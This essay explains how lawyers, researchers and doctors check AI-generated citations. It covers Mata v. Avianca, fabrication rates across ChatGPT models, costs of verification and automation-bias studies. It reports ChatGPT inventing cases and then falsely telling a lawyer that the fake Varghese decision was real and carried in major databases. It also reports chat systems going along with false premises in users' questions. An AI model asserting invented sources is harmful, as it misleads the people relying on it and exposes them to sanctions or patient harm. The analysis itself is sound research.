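# How professionals check AI-generated citations, and why false ones get through

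## AI-generated citations, the ways they go wrong, and who must check them

An AI-generated citation is a reference to a source, such as a court decision or a journal article, that a language model has written into a draft. Lawyers, researchers, doctors and consultants now sign work that contains these references and are responsible for any that are false. Verifying a citation means comparing it, and the statement it supports, with the source itself, which is a much stronger check than deciding that the citation looks right. In a fabricated citation, the source does not exist, or the citation combines one source's name with another's volume and page number. In a misapplied citation, the source is real but does not say what the writer cites it for.

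The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in the federal district court in Manhattan. Judge P. Kevin Castel set out the facts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had missed the two-year limit for claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. On 1 March 2023, Mata's lawyers filed a response arguing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the two-year period, and they cited and quoted court decisions in support. At least six of those decisions were fakes generated by ChatGPT.

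Steven Schwartz did the research and wrote the response. His firm's account with Fastcase, a legal database, gave him limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and thought was "like a super search engine". He worked from the excerpts it generated and never had the full text of any of the invented decisions. He confirmed two of the cases on Fastcase but could not find the main one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He reasoned that it might be unpublished or difficult to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." It is unclear from his testimony whether he searched for it before the March filing or only before a later one in April. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, signed and filed the response because Schwartz had no right to practise in that court. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but opened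 none of the cases.

Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not locate most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel ran his own search, failed to find several of the cases, and in April ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca and Schwartz then filed more text from ChatGPT, with a note that the copies might be incomplete. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It answered that the case was real and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, both carried it. In his first affidavit, Schwartz suggested that he had asked before filing. In his second, he said he had asked after 4 May, when the court had already raised the possibility of sanctions and he strongly suspected that the case was fake. Castel counted the shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

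Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023) quotes this requirement from the order. According to Above the Law, a legal news site, he did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline, and he dismissed Mata's suit. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up in March or April, so the penalty was for the cover-up at least as much as for the citations. The search for *Varghese* was proper verification and gave the right result, but Schwartz disregarded it.

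### How a language model comes to cite nothing

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, and American case citations follow a very regular pattern. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The citation lists, in order, the parties, the volume of the Federal Reporter (second series), the page on which the decision begins, the exact page that should contain the cited material (the pinpoint), the court and the year. Training text contains so many such citations that a model learns the format easily, but which names go with which numbers is a separate fact for every case. The training text may contain little or nothing about an obscure case, and the model can still fill in every part of the citation with something plausible.

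The docket number of *Varghese* was in the correct format but belonged to another case, and its volume and page led to a decision of a different court. Two of the three judges named on it do sit on the court that had supposedly decided it. Only the legal analysis, which Castel called "gibberish", showed that the case was fake, and a reader had to get that far to notice. Schwartz's requests probably contributed to the problem, because he asked for cases in which bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, and then for more of them, as if such cases existed. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) write that chat systems tend to accept a false premise in the user's question.

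They compare a model that answers from training alone to a student in a closed-book exam. Retrieval-augmented generation is more like an open-book exam. The system first searches a document collection for text related to the question, then gives the model both the question and that text to answer from. Names and volume numbers can then come from a real record, so fewer citations point to sources that don't exist.

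Errors remain because the search can return the wrong document and the model can misread the right one. Most search systems look for similar wording, so they may return a passage that resembles the question but comes from another jurisdiction, or from a decision that a higher court has since overturned. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case by a different judge. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had held.

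These examples come from an experiment in which Magesh and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or claimed that a source supported a statement when it did not. By that measure, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on roughly 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a database. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

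The percentages are out of date because they describe products from early 2024, but the same type of error appears in newer work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a recent test of AI-written briefs by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on real decisions that a court had set aside, or conceded points that the client had no need to give up.

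### Five kinds of false citation

Liu and colleagues at Princeton listed five kinds of false legal citation, based on errors in real court filings. Journal references don't have case reporters or docket numbers, but they have corresponding parts that can be wrong in similar ways.

| Kind | Legal example | Scientific equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which a self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited; there is no such case | An article that no journal published |
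| Mismatched name | *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services*, with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* | A title paired with the DOI (permanent identifier) of another article |
| Wrong pinpoint | Page 511 of a decision, for material on page 514 (a constructed example) | The right article, but the wrong page or table |
| Altered quotation | A sentence on courts' power to punish bad-faith litigation, in quotation marks, that does not appear in the cited decision, *Chambers v. NASCO* | A quotation or a figure that differs from the one in the article |
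| Misrepresented content | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a rule on what a defamation plaintiff must prove, which the opinion does not contain | A trial cited for an effect that it did not find |

A non-existent case and a mismatched name are both fabricated citations, and searching a case database can expose either. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that checking for altered quotations, misrepresented content and wrong pinpoints requires access to the opinion. A citation with an altered quotation or misrepresented content is misapplied. A wrong pinpoint is borderline, since the decision may well support the statement on another page. Pinpoints are also awkward to check without a subscription, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

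One document can contain nearly all of these errors. Castel checked the citations in the fake *Varghese* opinion. *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.* does not exist, and the volume and page given for it belong to a different case. *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* is the name of a real Supreme Court decision, but the volume and page were those of a case about the Miccosukee Tribe. *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng* is real and was cited correctly, but the quoted words do not appear in it. *In re Rimstat* is also real, but the fake opinion cited it as authority on bankruptcy when it is about penalties for misconduct by lawyers.

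The list omits real cases that are no longer good law, which a brief may cite with the right page and an accurate summary. In the tests by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, *In re Arturo D.*, as valid and supported by *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. Neither finding *Arturo D.* nor reading it carefully would reveal this. To check, lawyers use a citator, a separate tool that records how later courts have treated each decision.

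Human writers also produce false citations. In briefs filed before 2022, Liu and colleagues found more than ten errors, such as volume 216 for volume 276 and "Plyer" for "Plyler". Wholly invented cases were rare, though a federal court in Puerto Rico dealt with one in 2009.

These errors also differ in how much harm they do. A misquotation that swaps one word for a synonym may change nothing, whereas a misstated holding can change who wins. Magesh and colleagues think that real sources cited for the wrong point are potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because to catch the error the reader has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. That seems right for readers who at least look cases up, but those who look up nothing will miss an invented case too.

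### How often models fabricate citations

Liu and colleagues also measured how the fabrication rate changed across successive ChatGPT models. They collected court filings that contained false citations and reconstructed 92 drafting prompts of the sort that could have produced them. One was a request for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation, with relevant cases, and included the facts of the plaintiff's finances. They gave each prompt to eight models, from a GPT-3.5 release of late 2023 to GPT-5.1 of November 2025, all of which had at some point been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the team checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions.

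About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, which was significantly higher than the rate for the August 2024 release of GPT-4o (p = 0.001).

These percentages count only non-existent cases and mismatched names. A real case cited for something it does not say counted as correct, so the total rate of false citations is at least this high. The percentages are not comparable to the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues reported, which is a share of answers rather than citations and includes misstatements of law. They cover free default models up to the end of 2025 and do not directly measure models released in 2026 or paid tools that search a legal database first.

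Even a low error rate per citation adds up over a document. Suppose a brief has twenty citations and errors occur independently. At a rate of 6.57%, about three in four such briefs would contain at least one fabricated citation, and at 1.23%, a little more than one in five would. Real errors probably cluster, which would mean fewer affected briefs but more errors in each.

Liu and colleagues also found that the newer models put more citations into each document and cited less familiar cases, both of which add to the reviewer's work. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which had been cited a median of over 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median fell as low as 105. Less famous cases may suit the argument better, but the reviewer is less likely to know them and has to look up more of them.

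### Who owes the check

In American federal courts, whoever presents a paper to the court is responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs, files or later advocates a document, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". LoDuca wrote none of the response but was responsible for it because he signed it. His firm shared the penalty because the rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers in all but exceptional circumstances. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He also noted that an incorrect statement of law does not in itself break this part of Rule 11, which suggests that a lawyer who misreads a real case in good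 faith is in a safer position than one who cites a case that does not exist.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer had cited a non-existent case supplied by ChatGPT. The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont held that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that they exist and are valid. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, advisory guidance from the same year, says that how much independent checking a competent lawyer must do depends on the AI tool and the task, but it expects lawyers to review the citations in anything submitted to a court and correct the errors. Some courts have since added this check to their rules. In May 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require that filings verify that the authorities in them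 exist and that the citations are accurate.

If the filer does not check the citations, the opposing lawyers, the judge's clerks and the judge have to, as happened in *Mata*. People without a lawyer are the least able to check. Liu and colleagues note that many of them do not know a model can invent a case, and that they lack access to the commercial databases.

In science, authors are responsible for their reference lists. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, excludes AI tools from authorship because they cannot take responsibility for the work, and holds human authors responsible for reviewing what these tools produce. A clinician who signs an AI-drafted note, or treats a patient based on an AI-drafted summary of the evidence, remains responsible for that patient's care. This duty comes from the general standard of professional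 care, which does not specify how many of the underlying papers the clinician has to read.

A person with a duty to check a citation may still miss the fault. Psychologists who study how people work with automated systems define automation bias as the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. They also distinguish two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong output, as Schwartz did when he copied *Varghese* into the response. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. A lawyer makes one by running a brief through a tool that flags non-existent cases, seeing no flags, and filing the brief with a misstated holding. Schwartz's testimony sounds much like automation bias, but it is weak evidence, because a lawyer facing sanctions has a strong reason to say that the machine misled him.

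### How many cases have come to light

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-generated false material, and at least one federal appeals court has cited it. The database had 116 cases on 25 May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 on 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). On 17 November 2026, Hicks put the total at more than 2,000 decisions worldwide. More than 800 of those involved licensed lawyers, and most of the others involved people representing themselves. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, because the database is now well known and Charlotin invites readers to send him cases he has missed.

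Charlotin's database counts decisions, so *Mata* is a single entry, although that entry lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. He includes a decision only if the court found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on AI-generated false material. An accusation by the other side is not enough. He makes an exception for some decisions in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed, and describes that as a judgement call. The database omits false citations with other causes, as well as those that nobody noticed or that lawyers corrected before a judge wrote about them. UNC Law Library also notes that the only visible cases are those in which somebody got caught and a court reported it. The database does not yield an error rate, because there is no count of all the filings with AI-generated citations.

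The mix of documented errors may also be unrepresentative. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal-forms company, of 3,609 documented errors: 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. Opponents and clerks can expose a fabricated case by searching for it, but somebody has to read the opinion to discover that a real case was misrepresented. Misrepresented cases therefore probably make up a larger share of undetected errors than of documented ones.

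## The steps of a citation check and what they cost

A full citation check involves answering six questions. The times in the table are assumptions, not measurements. They apply to a lawyer who has a database subscription and is looking for a case that exists.

| Question | Error it exposes | What the reader needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Invented case or article | Case database or DOI lookup, often free | 2 minutes, including the next question |
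| Do the name and location match? | One source's name with another's volume and page | The same record | Included above |
| Is the quotation exact? | Altered quotation | Full text | 1–3 minutes |
| Is the pinpoint right? | Wrong page or paragraph | Text with official page numbers | 1–2 minutes |
| Does the source support the claim? | Misrepresented content | Full text and knowledge of the subject | 15 minutes, often more |
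| Is the source still valid? | Overruled decision or retracted article | Citator or retraction database | 1–2 minutes, longer if there is a warning |

Liu and colleagues built a test set by planting errors in passages from real appeal briefs. One passage cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223, 1224, for the claim that people can sue members of the US Parole Commission under section 1983, a federal civil-rights law, when the members act under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. *Fletcher* is a 2004 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington.

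One lookup answers the first two questions. Looking up volume 370, page 1223 shows that there is a decision there and that it is *Fletcher*. Anyone can do this on CourtListener for most published decisions. For a journal article, the checker enters the DOI and compares the title and authors that come back with those in the citation.

The passage doesn't quote *Fletcher*, but if it did, the reader would open the opinion and search for the words. The search is usually quick, but a failed one doesn't prove that the writer altered the quotation, because a bracket, an ellipsis or a hyphen can prevent a match. Sometimes the quotation is wrong. Liu and colleagues found a brief from before ChatGPT that quoted "so theoretical and broad" from an opinion that reads "so abstract and sweeping".

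The pinpoint citation to page 1224 is one of the planted errors, and a reader would need a copy with the official page numbers to catch it.

The other planted error is in the claim. The original brief referred to commissioners acting under the D.C. Revitalization Act, and the researchers replaced that statute with the Eighth Amendment. The new sentence sounds plausible and cites a real case on the right subject, so the reader has to read the opinion to find the error. This step takes longest because the reader must find the relevant part, separate the court's ruling from its summary of the parties' arguments, and decide whether the claim goes further than the ruling. In science, the reader may also have to pay for the article, since often only the title, authors and abstract are free.

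Last, the reader checks whether *Fletcher* is still valid. According to the brief, the court vacated the judgment on rehearing, on other grounds. A citator would normally show this, but the reader has to open the later decision to see whether the point about section 1983 still holds.

Liu and colleagues counted the steps software took to check citations. Their best checker, an AI agent built on GPT-5, could search databases and the web and decide what to do next. It averaged 16.9 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt contained only two case citations. It spent 46.6% of its steps searching inside opinions it had already opened and 21.0% looking up citations. A human would divide the work differently, but would probably also spend the largest share of it on the text of the opinions.

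In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) timed people on a much simpler check, comparing one number with a table on the same screen. Participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. A legal reader also has to find the document and understand it, so assuming 15 minutes to read a case is not excessive.

### Why an invented source takes longer to rule out

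A reader checking a citation can stop searching after finding one reliable record of the case. If the search finds nothing, there is no clear point at which to stop, because the case may be real but missing from the database. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 citations from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, about 10%. Most of the unmatched citations were identifiers that Westlaw or LexisNexis had assigned.

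A rough calculation suggests that most citations that fail the first search are real, so a failed search proves little. Suppose that the database is missing 10% of the real citations in an AI-written brief and all of the fabricated ones. If 6.57% of all the citations are fabricated, the rate for GPT-5.1, then about 41% of the missing ones are fabricated. At 1.23%, the rate for the best GPT-4o release, about 11% are.

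The reader therefore has to look elsewhere. One of the briefs cited *Alamar Ranch v. County of Boise* by its Westlaw number. The GPT-5 agent searched CourtListener for the name and found nothing. A web search confirmed that there had been a lawsuit of that name in the federal court in Idaho, but did not find the decision. A lookup of the Westlaw number also failed. At step 20, the agent searched the web for the content attributed to the decision and found the document on a government website. The date and content fitted, so the agent judged the citation probably correct, though it could not confirm the page.

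If the case had been invented, the agent could have made all the same searches and been no closer to an answer. In 31.8% of excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, mainly after reaching a dead end.

A lawyer checking her own draft can delete any case she can't confirm within a few minutes. She may lose a useful real case this way, but she avoids the open-ended search needed to prove that a case is fake.

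### When a check pays for itself

A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the citation is false, d is the chance that the check catches it if it is false, L is the loss if the false citation goes out, and c is the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. A check reduces that to p × (1 − d) × L but costs c. The difference in expected loss is p × d × L, so the check pays if this exceeds c.

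L should be the loss from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure, since a false citation may go unnoticed. If exposure would cost the lawyer $10,000 and has a one-in-four chance, L is $2,500. The formula leaves out false alarms and the time it takes to replace a bad citation. Including them would make checking somewhat less worthwhile.

This example assumes a brief with 30 citations and a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour. The two fabrication rates are those measured for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The other inputs are also assumptions.

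| | Looking up each citation | Reading each source |
|---|---|---|
| Time per citation | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost per citation (c) | $10 | $75 |
| Chance that it is false (p) | 1.23% or 6.57% fabricated | 5% misapplied |
| Chance of catching it (d) | 100% | 80% |
| Check pays if the loss (L) exceeds | about $813 or $152 | $1,875 |
| Time for 30 citations | 1 hour | 7.5 hours |
| Cost for 30 citations | $300 | $2,250 |

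If errors occur independently, the chance that the brief contains at least one fabricated citation is 31% at the lower rate and 87% at the higher one. An hour of lookups is worth the money. If a fabricated citation led to a $5,000 loss, equal to the fine in *Mata*, each $10 lookup would save an expected $61.50 even at the lower rate.

Reading the source is less clearly worth the cost. If a misapplied citation causes a $5,000 loss, reading costs $75 per citation and saves an expected $200. That assumes 5% of citations are misapplied, which is a guess. If only 1% were, the loss would have to exceed $9,375 for reading to be worth the cost. At 5%, the brief has a 79% chance of containing at least one misapplied citation. If the lawyer reads every source and catches 80% of the errors, there is still a 26% chance that at least one remains.

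Treating each citation separately can be misleading if a court would impose the same fine for one invented case as for five. The lawyer should then compare the $300 cost of all the lookups with the fine multiplied by the chance that the brief contains any fabricated citation. At the lower rate, the lookups are worth their cost if the fine exceeds about $970. Checking only half of the list is poor value, because a single fake in the other half would trigger the whole fine.

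Someone without a subscription may also have to pay for access. Commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 per query, according to a county law library's guide cited by Liu and colleagues. At that price, even ignoring the person's time, a lookup is worth paying for only if the loss exceeds about $1,520 at the higher fabrication rate, or $8,130 at the lower one. Liu and colleagues contrast this with Canada, where a single free database, CanLII, has generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore reasonably say that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

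By this formula, it seems best to look up every citation but read only the sources that matter most to the argument, since a mistake about those causes the greatest loss. In court filings, however, *Park v. Kim* requires American lawyers to read the authorities they rely on, whether or not each reading is worth the effort.

In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) applies a similar condition to the broader question of whether courts, journals and other evaluators can afford to distinguish work based on years of human learning from cheap AI output. Cao argues that polished AI writing makes surface checks less informative, so evaluators need deeper, more expensive ones, and they stop checking once the cost exceeds the benefit. On this account, checking survives in law because sanctions make skipping it too costly, and Cao writes that lawyers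 now check AI-written briefs before filing them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the continuing growth in court decisions about fabricated citations. We can't tell from those decisions what share of lawyers check, but evidently many still don't.

### The verification-value paradox

If checking 30 citations takes a full working day, it could use up the time that the AI saved. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that this will happen often. He thinks that as AI makes lawyers more efficient, they will have a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, leaving them with little or no net benefit. According to eDiscovery Today's account of his argument, also titled *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), serious legal work is limited by the time, skill and ethical attention that verification requires,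 however quickly the model writes.

Yuvaraj says the checking has to be so thorough because a model has no understanding of whether its statements are accurate, and users often cannot see how it reached them. Lawyers, however, must stand by everything they produce. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), a commentary for general readers, he adds that mistakes become more damaging as people come to trust AI more, which makes checking more important. He calls the paradox a hypothesis there, and applies it to research, drafting and document review. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal writes in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that verification costs are low for low-stakes tasks and high for core legal work.

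This is partly right. Looking up 30 citations takes the same time whether two of them are fake or none are, so a more accurate model doesn't make the lookups faster, only less likely to find a problem. But checking time doesn't have to rise in step with the time saved. It depends on how many citations there are and how hard they are to check, while the time saved depends on how long the lawyer would have taken to research and write the brief without help.

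A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) rejects the idea. The critic argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that improving a draft that is 60% good is faster than starting from a blank page. Yuvaraj has no timings showing that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. The critic also says that many litigators never read the cases they cite, and instead rely on headnotes (short summaries printed above an opinion) or copy citations from earlier documents.

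This last point determines how much work AI has added. A lawyer who would have read all 30 cases anyway would have spent the seven and a half hours without AI. Using AI adds about one hour of lookups, plus any time she spends pursuing cases that don't exist or turn out to be useless. For a lawyer who used to rely on headnotes, the full eight and a half hours is new work. But he should have been doing most of it before he started using AI, so it seems wrong to attribute all of it to the tool.

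A reader who replied to the Slaw article thought AI obviously makes verification slower, because with a made-up case "you are never going to find it". The reader added that a lawyer also has to look for what the AI left out. This second point strongly supports Yuvaraj, because all six steps start from a citation already in the draft, so none will reveal an important case that the draft omits. To find that case, the lawyer has to do independent research, the task that AI was supposed to shorten.

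Neither side has conclusive evidence on whether AI saves time once checking is counted. The Slaw critic refers to a study of firms that use these tools but reports no hours from it. In data labelling, Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which reviewing a machine's suggestions was faster than labelling from scratch, though they add that the effect on quality is less well understood. Suggested labels are also easy to check, since the source is usually beside them. To test the paradox properly, researchers would have to time lawyers preparing comparable briefs with and without AI, and hold both groups to the same standard of checking. Until then, the paradox is plausible for research-heavy court work, especially with a general chatbot, but much less so for legal work as a whole.

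### Who pays when the filer doesn't check

Liu and colleagues write that when filers avoid this work, it falls to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges, whom courts consider badly placed to do it. Judges have called the result an "enormous waste of judicial resources".

In the example, a lawyer who skips the lookups saves one hour. If the opposing lawyer and the judge's clerk each look up all 30 citations, they spend two hours in total, and more if any case is missing. They can't just delete a citation they can't find, as the filer could have. The opponent will want to be fairly sure a case is fake before suggesting so to a court, and the judge will want to be even more sure before imposing a penalty.

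A filer may skip a check that would be worthwhile overall because other people bear part of the loss from a bad citation. Suppose a misapplied citation would cost the filer $1,000 and everyone else $2,000. Reading the source is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds $1,875, so a filer who considers only his own loss will not read it, even though the combined loss is $3,000. A court can correct this by making the filer pay the other side's fees, but only if somebody notices the error.

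Thirty citations is a modest number for an appeal. The briefs that Liu and colleagues collected averaged about 87, which at the same assumed speeds would take almost three hours to look up and about 22 hours to read. The longest brief had 193 pages and more than 1,000 citations, which would take about 33 hours to look up and 250 hours to read, or less if it cited the same cases repeatedly.

Newer models cite less familiar cases, which cost more to check because free databases are more likely to lack them. Liu and colleagues also cite Cheng-chi Chang's argument that cheaper drafting will lead people to file more documents. The total amount of checking could then grow even if the share of false citations fell.

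### Whether people check less when it takes more effort

Beck and colleagues tested this with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. The participants reviewed greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, which let them control the errors. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure, and marked each figure correct or incorrect. Some, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one incorrect.

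Having to enter the right figure made people less willing to mark suggestions as incorrect, and they let more wrong figures through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. Accuracy did not differ between the groups in a regression that took account of age, attitudes to AI and other factors. These scores come from the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions, so accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%.

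Equal accuracy is not very reassuring for citation checking, because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A lawyer who wrongly suspects a real case wastes some time or loses a useful authority, while one who accepts a fake case may face a penalty. A change that makes lawyers object less often to both real and fake cases could therefore increase the total harm without changing accuracy.

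The type of error made a much larger difference than the extra work did. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the accounting rules on the screen. The first two types resemble mistakes in a volume number or a case name, while the third is closer to a misapplied citation. If a lawyer caught 31% of misapplied citations instead of the assumed 80%, reading would pay for itself only above about $4,840. The 31% rate is probably too low for lawyers, who know more about law than most of these participants knew about emissions accounting.

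Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance at a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect, and it didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. Attitudes mattered more, with people who viewed AI favourably accepting more wrong figures than sceptics did. This result is based on fewer than half of the participants, because only 1,230 had completed the attitude survey a week earlier.

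*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) varied the effort of checking more directly. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was usually 80% accurate. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong answers that participants accepted. They expected people to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right.

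When people saw only a suggested exit, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. The researchers then gave some participants an explanation, a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighting made no clear difference in the easy and medium mazes, where people could manage without it, but it reduced overreliance in the hardest ones. People overrelied more with written directions such as "left, up, right" than with the highlighted path, and in an exploratory analysis the directions were no better than no explanation.

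In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistake obvious. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. In the fifth experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. The £0.75 bonus may have had a different effect because it went only to the top tenth, while the maze participants earned money for every correct answer. Beck and colleagues suggest that their bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people may already have been trying as hard as they could.

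The maze results suggest that a citation is easier to check when it links directly to the supporting passage, because the reader can compare the claim with the source at once. A bare volume and page number is more like the written directions. The link helps only if it leads to the genuine source. In the experiments, the maze was always on the screen, so participants could see whether the path was possible. Schwartz could not verify his citations against the extra text from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT had generated that text too.

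Most lawyers have far more at stake than people doing short paid tasks online, and this may make them more careful. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task. The four that found no automation bias all used experts on tasks suited to their field. Three of the nine also did this, and they found much weaker evidence of automation bias than the other six.

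## What professionals do when they review AI drafts

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They gave 936 examples of how they had used it in their real work, rather than in tasks done for small payments, such as solving mazes or checking emissions figures. Nearly all of them used ChatGPT, and 72% were under 35. Computing was the most common field, at just under a fifth.

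Participants said they thought critically in 555 of the examples, or 59%. The share in which they verified the output must be lower, because their descriptions of critical thinking also included rewording a prompt and changing the tone of an email. The researchers had shown them examples beforehand, such as checking whether code was accurate, which may have led some to report more checking than they otherwise would have.

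In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing the AI's output with something else. One nurse, for example, checked a ChatGPT pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetics against her hospital's guidelines. Only 23 people described checking that the sources the AI cited were real and reputable. The answers were open-ended, so some people may have checked sources without mentioning it. Many of the tasks also probably involved no citations.

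Participants also rated their confidence on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task was associated with about half the odds of critical thinking (log-odds coefficient −0.69, p < 0.001), equivalent to a drop from a 59% chance to about 42%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task unaided was associated with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer with about 36% higher odds, though the evidence for these two associations is weaker (p = 0.026 and p = 0.046).

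We can't tell from a survey whether confidence in the AI causes people to check less, because the same person reports both, and someone who trusts ChatGPT with an easy task may be right to. General trust in AI had no detectable effect on critical thinking once the researchers accounted for confidence in the AI at the particular task. One participant wrote that ChatGPT "usually gives good answers" to straightforward factual questions. A case citation looks like a straightforward fact, so a lawyer who has seen the model explain a legal rule well could easily trust its citations as much.

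When people explained why they hadn't thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, more than the 44 who mentioned lack of time. Another 58 said they had trouble judging the output, for example because they didn't know the subject. Eleven said it wasn't their job, including someone who wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left the verification to another part of the team. By contrast, 116 people said they thought critically because a mistake could do harm. One pharmacist double-checked a professional development record because an error might get her suspended.

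### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, doctors missed most of the serious errors in AI drafts, though they said they liked the drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, twenty primary care doctors from the Baltimore–Washington area each saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors could edit the replies before "sending" them.

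Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, and another gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not address signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and on average a doctor missed two thirds of them. Only one doctor corrected all four. Seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least four others edited the draft but left the error in. Edits are therefore poor evidence that a reviewer has checked the facts.

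Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Those opinions were fair for the drafts as a whole, since 14 of the 18 had no serious error, but they didn't help the doctors find the four that did.

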